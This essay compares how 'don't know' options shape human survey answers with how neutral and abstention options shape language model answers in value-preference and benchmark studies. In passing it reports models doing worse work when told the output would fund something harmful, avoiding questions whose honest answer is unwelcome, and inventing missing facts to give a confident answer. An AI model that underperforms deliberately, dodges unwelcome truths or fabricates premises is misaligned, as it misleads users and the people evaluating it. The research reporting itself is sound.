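Khan and colleagues changed the available replies for one model and one topic. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) changed them for 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. They asked whether the values a model endorses in the abstract (its stated preferences) match those it favours in particular situations (its revealed preferences).

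For stated preferences, they asked models to choose between every pair of values, in both orders and in five wordings. They typically asked which of the two values should generally take priority when they conflict. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the model plays an AI system, such as one monitoring a clinical trial, that faces a hard decision. Each dilemma offers two actions, and earlier researchers had labelled the values that support each one. When a model chose an action, the values behind it scored a win and the values behind the other action scored a loss. They converted these results into chess-style ratings, which ranked the values from 1 to 16. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so "revealed" here means a choice in a described situation.

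Mahajan and colleagues asked the questions in a forced format with two answers and in an expanded format that added "Equal Preference" and "Depends". In the expanded format, models chose one of these neutral options on 48.2% to 100% of the stated-preference questions. Their answers to the dilemmas varied even more. Meta's Llama models mostly kept choosing an action, while versions of one small Mistral model chose a neutral option almost every time.

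The researchers dropped all neutral replies and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
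|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral replies allowed | Forced | Markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral replies allowed | Neutral replies allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

With 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 means that a value's two ranks typically differ by about six places. At 0.7, they differ by fewer than four.

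To see why the correlation rose, suppose a model has a real preference in only five of the 15 comparisons involving privacy, and favours privacy in four of them. In the other ten it has no preference, but some quirk of the format makes it pick privacy three times. Privacy then wins seven of its 15 forced choices, or 47%. Suppose creativity wins only one of the five comparisons where the model has a real preference, but eight of the ten where it has none. Creativity then wins nine of 15, or 60%, and ranks above privacy. If the model can answer "Equal" when it has no preference, and the researcher discards those answers, privacy scores 80% and creativity 20%. The second ranking is a better guide to what the model will do in a dilemma where the two conflict.

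Removing neutral replies from the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect, because too few choices were left. A model that is neutral in 95% of 3,000 dilemmas leaves 150 choices to rank 16 values, so one or two picks can move a value several places. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time from the comparison. Because most replies were neutral, a correlation near zero in this format is not evidence that models act against their stated values.

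The neutrality rates can be read in more than one way. The last reply on the list combined two different answers, "it depends" and "I cannot decide". Someone who thinks privacy should usually give way in medical emergencies but not in advertising has a view, and "it depends" is the right way to report it. Mahajan and colleagues also swapped the order of the two values but always put the neutral replies third and fourth, so a preference for the letters C or D may have affected some models' rates. Neither point explains why the rates differed so much between families of models that received the same list.

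In a final experiment, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether a model's stated ranking could guide its choices. They put each model's own ranking in its instructions, told it to follow that order strictly, and ran the dilemmas again. A few models' choices then matched their rankings slightly better, but many models' choices, including those of all the Claude models, matched less well.

### Testing models for non-attitudes

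*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on Converse, Zaller and others for three signs of a non-attitude: it changes over time, is unrelated to the person's other attitudes, and doesn't predict behaviour. Survey researchers also check whether an answer changes when the question is reworded.

Many recent models answer consistently when retested. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a survey of 42 forced-response questions on topics such as human nature and the purpose of life. They ran the survey ten times on each model. On about half of the 119 positions the questions covered, every model gave the same verdict every time.

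Models imitating particular people also often give consistent answers when asked again. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) repeated a survey 20 times with the same simulated respondents. Of 31 models, 23 matched or beat a published human reliability figure of 0.78, though the weakest scored 0.52. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated respondents with people who answered twice, ten days apart. The people changed sides 8.1% of the time. On a Qwen model, simulated respondents built by existing methods changed sides 15% to 18% of the time. On a Gemma model, nearly every kind of simulated respondent changed sides less often than the people did.

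These figures don't mean what they would mean for people. A survey researcher has to wait before asking a question again, because respondents remember their earlier answers and may repeat them to appear consistent. A model can answer the same question ten times in a minute with no trace of its earlier answers, so it doesn't have this problem. But the time between interviews also gives a person's opinion a chance to change, as the teacher's did between May and June, while a model given an identical prompt gets no new information.

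Variation in a model's answers may also come entirely from a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likelier words. At temperature 1, it draws answers according to the model's own probabilities, and at temperature 0 it takes the most likely answer. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 60% and "disagree" 40%, two answers drawn at temperature 1 will match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which is close to chance. At temperature 0 they will nearly always match, so the same model will appear to have a firm opinion. Mahajan and colleagues used temperature 0 and took the stability of their rankings as a sign of genuine tendencies, but the setting almost guarantees that stability. A researcher who can see the model's probabilities learns more from them than from repeating the question, however many times.

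Rewording a question or changing its setting is therefore a better counterpart to the passing of time. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from international surveys and either reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. Either change often moved the answers of leading models by more than the typical difference between countries. People are also sensitive to context, as the experiment on communist reporters showed, but the earlier question in that experiment raised a relevant consideration, whereas listing "very important" last instead of first does not.

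These shifts do not necessarily contradict the steadiness that Mazeika and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders and compared whole rankings, while Khan and colleagues measured how far individual answers moved. Rankings can stay the same while levels shift, as happened in Didenko and colleagues' scenarios.

Instructions can shift answers further. Lopez-Sola and colleagues put a single sentence, such as "You are a philosopher", before the questions. This had little effect on beliefs about whether the world is good or safe, but it shifted answers on the broader survey. The effect was larger for "You are a tax accountant" and largest for a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. A 171-word text on mindfulness and compassion shifted more than half of the positions. A person given such a sentence would normally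 treat it as a role to play. It is harder to separate a model from the role it is playing, because its usual manner as an assistant is also a role, learned in training.

Models do worst when their forced choices are compared with their behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which ranked either high or low in that model's utilities. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

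When the prompt simply urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, which suggests that even a model trained always to do its best can do better work. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse. So the models responded to the stakes in some cases, but not to differences in their own rankings.

Other comparisons are almost as discouraging. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Kovač and colleagues in which models' professed values correlated at below 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task. They also cite STONIC, a test of 35 model configurations, where the typical correlation between questionnaire answers and free-text responses to situations was about 0.04. Zhou and Ackerman mention an exception by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted which donations they advised and which requests they refused, though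 the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

Wang and colleagues made each model carry out the task it chose, which avoided the gap between stated and actual choices. Nearly all of the 20 models preferred abstract, reflective questions to ordinary ones from the website Quora, and they tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. These are consistent patterns of behaviour, so it would be wrong to call them non-attitudes. However, they concern which tasks a model chooses and don't show that it would act on a ranking of countries or religions.

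### What a neutral reply may hide

The same 20 models also avoided questions that asked for an ethical judgement. Developers have reasons to encourage this, and Wen and colleagues recommend that models abstain when users ask for their personal opinions. Training may therefore have made a model likely to answer "No preference", regardless of what its other choices would suggest. Sturgis and Smith suspected that many people chose the middle answer to hide their ignorance of a bill, whereas a model's neutral answer could hide a leaning.

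Post-training can change what a model reports. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave one of their surveys to two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, one with pretraining only and the other post-trained as an assistant. The pretrained version rated the world about as good and as safe as people do, and the assistant rated it significantly lower. Neither set of answers is a better guide to what the model really thinks. The pretrained version continues text by many writers, so its answers may reflect their views.

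Ajayi and colleagues' test suggests a way to check whether a neutral reply means that a model values two options equally. Suppose a model answers "No preference" between saving ten people in one country and ten in another. If it values lives in both countries equally, it should prefer saving eleven people in the second country to saving ten in the first. If it still answers "No preference", the reply doesn't express equal value. It could be a refusal to compare lives at all, a position some people sincerely hold, or a stock phrase. To find out whether the model favors one country, a researcher would have to look at what it does in a task that doesn't mention the comparison, such as dividing a relief budget between the two.

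## What a "don't know" option does to human answers

A person who answers "don't know" to an opinion question may have no opinion, or may have one but not want to work it out. Survey researchers have disagreed for decades about which is more common, and their advice on whether to offer a "don't know" option depends on it. Offering the option keeps meaningless answers out of the results if most people who choose it have no opinion, but it loses real opinions if most are saving themselves effort.

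### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can offer a "don't know" option more or less openly. The most open way is a filter question, which asks whether respondents have an opinion before asking what it is. A less open way is to list "don't know" among the answers. In many interviews, the interviewer doesn't mention the option but accepts it from anyone who volunteers it. Forced choice is the other extreme and doesn't allow "don't know" as an answer.

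The first explanation follows from Converse's view that people without an opinion answer more or less at random. When offered a DK option, they choose it instead.

The second comes from the psychologist Jon Krosnick, who in 1991 applied the idea of satisficing to surveys. He argued that people shortcut the steps of answering when the question is hard, when they find such thinking difficult, or when they don't care much about the survey. Some go through the steps carelessly and take the first acceptable answer. Others skip the memory search and the judgement and look for a reply that needs no defending, such as "don't know". Someone who has a view on nuclear power but would need half a minute to work out how to express it can tick "don't know" instead.

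Both explanations predict more DKs when the option is offered, especially on hard questions and among less informed people, so a rise in DKs can't settle the dispute. But they make different predictions about the remaining answers. Suppose that 80% of respondents have opinions, that their answers in two interviews correlate at 0.6, and that the other 20% flip coins. If everyone must answer and both groups split evenly, the overall correlation is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. A DK option that removes only the coin-flippers raises it to 0.6. If instead everyone has an equally firm opinion and some people choose DK to avoid work, the correlation is 0.6 with or without the option, which only reduces the number of answers. The same reasoning applies to correlations between related attitudes, such as views on nuclear power and on the environment, because random answers weaken those too.

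The explanations also differ on when in an interview people should choose the option. Satisficing should produce more DKs towards the end of a long interview, because respondents tire. If DKs instead reflect a lack of opinion, they should be about as common at question 80 as at question 8.

### Asking again without the option

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of the early experiments in the 1970s, giving randomly chosen halves of a sample different versions of a question. In one, interviewers asked Americans whether Russian leaders were basically trying to get along with America. About 15% said they didn't know when the interviewer hadn't mentioned that option, compared with about 38% when the interviewer began by saying that not everyone has an opinion on such matters. Schuman and Presser used the term "floaters" for people who would give an opinion on one version and say "don't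 know" to the other. Because each respondent was asked only one version, the researchers could estimate the share of floaters by subtraction but couldn't identify them individually, and they described their understanding of these people as "rudimentary".

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked Americans about the federal estate tax and offered some of them a "don't know" option. They later asked those respondents the same question without it. One floater, an anonymous respondent who had chosen "don't know" the first time, complained in writing that they had no idea what to answer the second time and that their reply should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

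Other floaters do seem to have opinions. In a Swedish study from 1993, Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg used three questions about nuclear power, which Sweden had put to a referendum. The first offered a DK option, and 15% took it. The other two came later without the option, and only 3% and 4% failed to answer them. According to Krosnick and Presser, the answers to the two later questions correlated at 0.41 among people who had first said "don't know", compared with 0.82 among everyone else. The later answers also correctly predicted referendum votes in 76% of cases for the first group and 94% for the second.

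These figures allow a rough estimate of how many "don't know" answers concealed an opinion. If some of the people who gave them were like everyone else and the rest chose at random, a correlation of 0.41 implies that half had opinions (0.41 ÷ 0.82). The votes imply about 59%, since random answers would match votes half the time and (76 − 50) ÷ (94 − 50) is 0.59. It is equally possible that nearly all of them had opinions, but weaker ones. Either way, a referendum is about the most favourable case for satisficing theory, because a national campaign gives almost everyone something to think about.

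In the broadest test, *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. Less educated respondents were the most likely to choose the "no opinion" option. People also chose it more often later in the survey, when they put little effort into answering, and when they answered secretly instead of aloud. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time or less responsive to a deliberate change in the question. If many of the extra answers had been random, responsiveness should have fallen. In *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, McClendon and Alwin (1993) compared questions with and without filters in two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio. Krosnick and Presser count the results among several that show no gain in reliability from filtering.

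The timing result is good evidence for satisficing, but the secrecy result fits both explanations. A respondent who answers in secret can avoid work without an interviewer noticing, and can also admit ignorance without embarrassment. The education result is ambiguous too, since less educated people may find the task harder or may know less about the issue.

Finding no gain in reliability is weaker evidence against non-attitudes than it seems. Suppose that 15% of people would choose "don't know" if it were offered, and half of them have no opinion. Only 7.5% of the answers to a forced-choice question would then be random, which would lower a correlation of 0.6 to about 0.56. With 500 people answering each version, differences of that size often arise by chance, so an experiment could easily miss non-attitudes on this scale.

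Effort and education don't explain every "don't know" answer, either. Laurison found in *Willingness to State an Opinion* that lower-income Americans say "don't know" to political questions more often than others, even after allowing for their education, measured cognitive ability and engagement with the survey. People who often said "don't know" were also less likely to vote. Some respondents may therefore decline because they see politics as other people's business. Others use the option to hide an opinion. Elkjær and Wlezien cite work by Adam Berinsky, who found that the option let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers about racial integration.

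### Obscure issues and less informed people

The surveys behind the 2002 study took place around 1990, face to face or by telephone. Most surveys now run online, where people almost never decline to answer unless the screen offers a way to. In *Public opinion without opinions*, Van de Maat (2019) asked 5,728 members of a Dutch internet panel 14 opinion questions, giving each person one of four versions. When both the question and the list of answers mentioned "don't know", people declined 16% of the time, compared with 14% when only the list mentioned it. A third group had no "don't know" option, but the introduction told them they could skip questions. They declined 1% of the time. The fourth group could not continue without answering.

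Elkjær and Wlezien found even fewer skips among 4,810 Americans from the online panel Prolific in late 2022. They asked whether people supported or opposed policies on eight issues, and showed a random half of them a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip. Without the option, people skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. With it, they skipped or answered "don't know" 2,868 times, or 15%. The rate was 38.5% for the estate tax, 20% for capital gains tax, and between about 6% and 13% for the other issues, which included abortion, the minimum wage and vaccine mandates. The option therefore changed some people's answers even on abortion.

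Forcing everyone to answer hardly moved results towards an even split across the whole sample, although Elkjær and Wlezien had predicted that it would, because random answers should have that effect. The average shift in the balance between support and opposition was one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Only the result on vaccine mandates moved reliably, by three points. Leaving out the "don't know" option would therefore matter little to a newspaper that reports which side is ahead, but it might matter to one that reports majorities. Average support for the policies was 67.3% of all respondents without the option and 58.8% with it, and on three issues a majority disappeared when the option was offered.

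The shifts were larger among the 18% of respondents who answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly. When "don't know" was available, 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the estate tax, compared with almost exactly half when it wasn't. Forcing an answer also moved this group's responses towards an even split, by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 on an infrastructure bill. The best-informed respondents' answers barely changed on these issues, so the format affected how much the two groups appeared to disagree. On abortion and infrastructure, it also changed which group appeared more supportive.

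On the estate tax question, 56% of the less informed group chose "don't know" when it was offered. If all of them had guessed at random when it wasn't, support for keeping the tax would have been 0.44 × 39% + 0.56 × 50%, or about 45%. The actual figure was nearer 50%, but the difference is within the margin of error. It is therefore quite possible that nearly everyone in the group who would have said "don't know" was guessing on this question.

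On three other issues, including capital gains tax, less informed people's answers did not move in the predicted direction. These people may have had opinions after all, or they may have guessed from whatever the question's wording brought to mind, as people do when asked about fictitious bills, and such guesses don't necessarily split evenly.

People were also surer of their answers when the "don't know" option was available, by 0.39 points on a four-point scale for the estate tax, presumably because the unsure people had chosen it. If so, those who would have said "don't know" averaged about 2.4 when they had to answer, between "not very sure" (2) and "fairly sure" (3). Elkjær and Wlezien treat the rise in confidence as evidence against satisficing, since satisficing gives no obvious reason for the rise. But a weak opinion takes more effort to bring to mind than a strong one, so people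 who choose "don't know" to avoid effort should also tend to be unsure.

Elkjær and Wlezien estimate from the shifts towards an even split that 37% of the people who would have chosen "don't know" guessed at random when the option was missing. The other 63% had a preference and would have used the option to save effort. The estimated share who guessed was 73% among the least informed and 4% among the best informed. These estimates assume that guesses split evenly and that people who avoid the effort of answering have the same preferences, on average, as people who make that effort. Either assumption could be wrong, but the overall result is close to what the Swedish figures imply.

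### Guessing on political knowledge questions

Factual questions make the dispute easier to settle, because a researcher can check whether the answers are correct. Political scientists often measure knowledge by asking a series of questions, such as who holds an office, and counting the correct answers. Mondak (1999), in *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, objected that this count treats a wrong answer and a "don't know" the same, although the two follow different patterns in the data.

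Two people might each know the answers to four out of ten questions with three options each. If one guesses on the other six, they get two right on average and score six. If the other says "don't know" to all six, they score four. The researcher then records a difference in knowledge, although the two differ only in their readiness to guess. Mondak therefore recommended leaving out the option, as exam designers do, so that everyone guesses. Luck then adds noise to each person's score but doesn't favour bold people over cautious ones. Miller and Orr supported this advice with a web experiment that encouraged "don't know" answers in one version, discouraged them in another and left the option out of a third. Estimates of political knowledge were highest in the third.

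Higher scores are what blind guessing would produce as well. If people who say "don't know" are hiding knowledge, they should do better than chance when someone makes them answer. With m options, where h is the share who really know:

Share correct = h + (1 − h) / m

If everyone who doesn't know the answer to a three-option question guesses at random, 33% correct means that nobody knew it, and 40% means that 10% did. In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, Sturgis, Allum and Smith asked people who had said "don't know" for their best guess, and those guesses were no better than chance.

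Robert Luskin and John Bullock reached a similar conclusion in 2011. They randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the same factual questions. One version told people to say "don't know" if they were unsure, another was neutral, and the third didn't offer the option and had interviewers press anyone who chose it anyway. They found no sign that discouraging "don't know" answers revealed hidden knowledge, because lucky guesses could explain any extra correct answers. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* puts the share of people who know a fact but still choose "don't know" at roughly 3%, based on this study and several others.

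*Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option* (2021) repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. Two gave the same result, but on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, respondents did hide knowledge behind "don't know". The paper's explanation is that these workers often meet trick questions that check whether they are paying attention, and have learned to avoid mistakes. So "don't know" can mean "I'm not certain enough to risk it" in one group and ignorance in another.

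Ghassim's *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses* (2021) reports experiments on more than 32,000 people in ten countries. Offering a "don't know" option increased "don't know" answers most on knowledge questions. It lowered the share of all respondents who answered correctly but raised the share of correct answers among those who gave one. A drop in guessing alone can produce both effects. If 50 of 100 people know the answer to a three-option question and the rest guess, about 67 will be right. If 30 of those who don't know choose "don't know" instead, only about 57 will be right, or 81% of the 70 who answer. Ghassim thinks the option also discouraged some people from looking up the answers.

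These results support Mondak's claim that a count of correct answers partly measures willingness to guess, but not the further suspicion that "don't know" answers conceal much knowledge. Removing the option makes scores fairer between bold and cautious people, but the designer can no longer tell who was guessing.

### Who is readier to guess

Women say "don't know" more often than men in many surveys. The Argument's *What women "don't know"* looked at 98 questions from the magazine's polls that offered the option, and women chose it more often on 90 of them. The average gap was under five percentage points. Six of the eight exceptions related in some way to parenting, and the other two asked about voting intentions and approval of President Trump.

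The gap could mean that women have less information on most of these topics, or that men with the same information are readier to answer. Mary-Kate Lizotte and Andrew Sidman tried to separate the two using political knowledge questions from 12 national surveys, where women's rate of DKs was about one and a half times men's. They used a model from educational testing that gives each question a minimum chance of success through guessing:

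P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's knowledge, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates people who know more from people who know less, and c is the chance that someone who knows nothing gets it right. The model estimates all four from the pattern of answers. Someone who identifies a foreign leader but can't name the US president probably guessed, so that correct answer raises their estimated knowledge only slightly. The Argument reports that allowing for guessing shrank the gap between men's and women's measured knowledge by 36.4%. Almost two-thirds of the gap remains to be explained by something else, such as differences in political interest or in what people learn at work.

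Bullock wrote in a comment on The Argument's article that, in his and Luskin's data, some women who said "don't know" probably did know the answer, while men who said it did not. He stressed that for both sexes the reply usually reflected real ignorance.

Evidence on personality is less consistent. Mondak thought that stable traits make some people guess and others hold back. But Elkjær and Wlezien cite a 2017 study by Stephen Jessee, which found that "don't know" answers mostly showed a lack of knowledge, regardless of respondents' "Big Five" traits, psychology's standard personality traits. A narrower trait, such as dislike of being wrong, might still matter.

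### A personal cut-off for answering

Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, uses a threshold model. Each person has some degree of confidence in a possible answer and says "don't know" if that confidence falls below a personal cut-off. Two equally unsure people can therefore reply differently if their cut-offs differ. Much of the argument so far has instead assumed that people either have an answer or don't.

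The model implies that the share of people who say "don't know" is evidence of how confident the others are, because a harder question pushes some people below the cut-off and brings the rest closer to it. Suppose everyone's cut-off is 40 on a confidence scale from 0 to 100. If confidence on an easy question is spread evenly from 30 to 100, 14% say "don't know" and the rest have an average confidence of 70. If confidence on a harder question is spread evenly from 10 to 80, 43% say "don't know" and the rest have an average confidence of 60.

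Graham found that across 161 questions from 11 surveys conducted between 1993 and 2019, the percentage of people who said "don't know" explained about half the variation between questions in the average confidence of everyone else. It predicted confidence best when the questions were similar. For questions asking people to rate two recent presidents and ten candidates for the 2020 Democratic nomination, it explained more than 90% of the variation.

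People who do give an answer can still be very unsure of it. A later study by Graham, described in George Washington University's *Poll Respondents Lack Confidence in False Beliefs*, found that people who endorse a false claim in a poll are usually guessing, and most feel considerable doubt. If the poll records only their answers, they appear to believe the claim.

The model also makes the two original explanations easier to combine. A person who doesn't bother to search memory will feel less confident than one who does, and may fall below the cut-off despite having something to report. A person with nothing to find will fall below it however hard they try. An interviewer who presses for an answer lowers the cut-off, and a strongly worded filter raises it. Krosnick and Presser describe experiments by Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz in which such filters led people to expect that the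 next questions would require a lot of knowledge, which may discourage people with ordinary opinions from answering.

A single DK therefore doesn't show how unsure someone is, since the researcher sees neither their confidence nor their cut-off. The women in The Argument's polls could have been less confident than the men, or equally confident with higher cut-offs. Either could produce the same number of DKs.

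### Whether to offer the option

Both sides of the original dispute were partly right. Some people choose "don't know" to avoid work, particularly late in a survey and on issues where they have views. Others have no view to report, and they are most common among less informed people on obscure issues. Elkjær and Wlezien therefore advise researchers to consider leaving the option out for prominent issues, where it mainly reduces the number of answers, and including it for obscure ones, especially when comparing groups that differ in how much they know.

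Pew Research Center's *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* illustrates the second case. Pew, a US polling organisation, asked online panels in the United States and Australia about foreign leaders, and offered half of each sample the reply "Never heard of this person". Without that option, 34% of Americans said they had some confidence in Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, and 42% said they had not too much. With it, those figures fell by 14 and 17 percentage points, while the shares with a lot of confidence or none at all hardly changed. Satisficing is a poor explanation for these drops, because someone with a view on Modi might say "no opinion" to save time but has less reason to deny ever having heard of him. Around three in ten Americans seem to choose a moderate rating when they have to rate someone they have never heard of.

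Pew found the same shift away from the middle answer when it asked Australians about China. Without a "Not sure" option, 47% rated Chinese universities as average, and with it 33% did. Someone who saw only the first figure would conclude that almost half of Australians think Chinese universities are average, when many of them didn't know. Comparisons between countries mostly changed little, because the differences between countries were far larger than those between formats. Pew concluded that the option lets people report their views more precisely, and said it was inclined to include a "Not sure" option in future online surveys of this kind.

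The drift is also a problem for "neither agree nor disagree", a common substitute for "don't know". The Argument sometimes uses this substitute, and was encouraged to find that men and women chose it at nearly identical rates. But if people without opinions choose it too, the gap between men and women disappears because those people are counted together with people who really are neutral.

Asking twice avoids most of these problems. On some questions, The Argument offers "don't know" first and then asks those who choose it which way they lean, so it records both the uncertainty and the leaning. The second question costs money, and a leaning may be only a guess, but the pollster can report it separately. Bullock thinks that on knowledge questions it may be wise to press people for an answer after they have said "don't know", but that removing the option entirely would be a great mistake. He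 does not claim that this extends to opinion questions. For those, Elkjær and Wlezien recommend asking people directly how sure they are, since hardly anyone skips a question online and a forced answer gives no other sign of doubt.

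## What an option to abstain does to model answers

Survey respondents who say "don't know" to a factual question seldom know the answer, but language models often abstain on questions they could have answered correctly. Models also make the opposite mistake and answer questions that have no answer. How often they make either mistake depends heavily on the prompt's instructions about abstaining.

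### Questions with no right answer

The closest counterpart to a fictitious bill is a factual question that nobody could answer, because it asks about something invented, assumes something false or leaves out a necessary fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The models replied in their own words, and a separate model judged whether each reply declined to answer, expressed doubt or pointed out the problem. The judging model agreed with human judges 88% of the time.

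Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about things nobody knows to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical cases. Larger Llama models abstained no more reliably than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The models often expressed doubt about the question in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, sometimes after making up the missing information.

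The reward is the most likely cause of the drop in abstention. Tülu 3, a family of open models, has public versions from each stage of post-training. The first two stages mostly raised abstention, but the last, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, lowered it. If all the training problems have solutions, the model has no chance to learn that some problems don't.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Kim and Jung tested several newer ones in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (October 2026), using 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions with the correct option removed. They excluded questions where another option might still count as correct. A model could pick a remaining option or reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt listed the scoring as 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and included an instruction to abstain if no listed option was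 valid. Gemini 3.0 Flash abstained on 90% of the questions, GPT-5 on 88%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 79% and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano on 48%.

A model might pick a wrong option because it can't do the mathematics. Kim and Jung therefore looked separately at the questions that each model had answered correctly every time when the right option was present. When the right option was absent, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10% of these questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19%.

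They then varied the prompt for six models. Averaged over the six, the share of these previously solved questions on which a model picked a wrong option was:

| Instruction about abstaining | Penalty for a wrong answer | Wrong option picked |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the scoring rule | 1 point | 36.1% |
| Abstain when uncertain | 1 point | 35.1% |
| Abstain if no option is valid | 1 point | 20.7% |
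| Abstain if no option is valid | 0.5 points | 21.1% |
| Abstain if no option is valid | 2 points | 20.5% |

Telling models that the options might all be wrong cut the rate by 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model. Quadrupling the penalty had almost no effect, and no model's rate varied by more than 1.5 points across the three penalties. Responding so little to the penalty can be reasonable, because a model that has worked out the answer and can't find it in the list should abstain whatever the penalty.

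The comparison between the two instructions is more telling. A list of options implies that one of them is right, just as Gill's four statements about the Metallic Metals Act implied that the Act existed. General advice about uncertainty leaves that assumption in place, so a model may pick the nearest option, as if the mismatch were its own error. The instruction about invalid options removes the assumption, but every model still picked some wrong options with that instruction.

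OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, abstained on 86% of the questions, while GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't, abstained on 69%. The damage that Kirichenko and colleagues found may therefore come from how developers trained reasoning models in 2025 rather than from reasoning itself, although the two OpenAI model families differ in many other ways.

Models are worse at abstaining outside mathematics. On 340 questions from a mix of subjects, GPT-5-mini abstained only 54% of the time. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* reports that leading models rarely chose "I abstain" on medical questions without a correct option, even when the researchers hid the question. A model can check a calculated number against the listed options, but a wrong treatment can still look like the best one listed.

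An option to abstain sometimes changes models' answers very little. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different kinds of source and no means of telling which was correct. Most models picked a side in the majority of cases even when they could reply "Can't be answered", and 11 of the 13 ranked the sources exactly as they had when forced to choose. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models filled gaps in people's stated preferences with arbitrary rules such as alphabetical order. An explicit "uncertain" option stopped this in some settings but not others.

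### One line that stops models answering

On questions that do have answers, a brief mention of abstaining can make models abstain much more often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 trivia questions. The models abstained on 4% of the questions when the prompt didn't mention abstaining. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 54%. In prompts that also stated a scoring rule, the same line raised it from 20% to 91%. The increase probably comes from naming the option rather than from restricting the reply, because asking for a short reply lowered abstention when Moon tried it alone.

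In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain about questions from PopQA, a set largely about little-known people and things. GPT-5 mini went from answering 97% of the questions to answering 29%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had answered nearly everything, still answered 70%. Llama 3 8B went from 96% to 0.2%, although about 31% of its answers would have been right.

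Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added an option to abstain without any advice on when to use it. Their main test used logic puzzles, in which the model reads some statements and decides whether a conclusion is true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third reply, three recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano, chose it 34.5% of the time on average, although it was never correct, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it couldn't determine the truth from the statements and would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

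Ling and colleagues conclude that models imitate the outward pattern of abstention, but a model that fails to find a proof may choose "Unknown" by honest mistake. In a logic puzzle, "Unknown" is also a substantive answer, meaning that the statements neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, and it is the correct answer to other items in both puzzle collections they used. Such mistakes would explain why the models, when asked, cited the puzzle rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. They would also explain why the same option had little effect on four-option questions about science and medicine, where "Unknown" is rarely a sensible answer.

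The wording of the option can also affect how often models choose it. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models that can process images on pictures with simulated fog. In thick fog, one Qwen model chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" on 85% of questions, but chose "I don't know" on only 53% when offered that instead. The wording made no difference for two other models. A fourth model chose the longer wording on 96% of questions about clear images.

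### Would the declined answers have been right?

Satisficing survey respondents choose "don't know" to avoid the work of answering. If models use an abstention option the same way, they should decline some questions they would have answered correctly. Researchers test this by asking the declined questions again without the option and comparing the models' accuracy with that of blind guessing.

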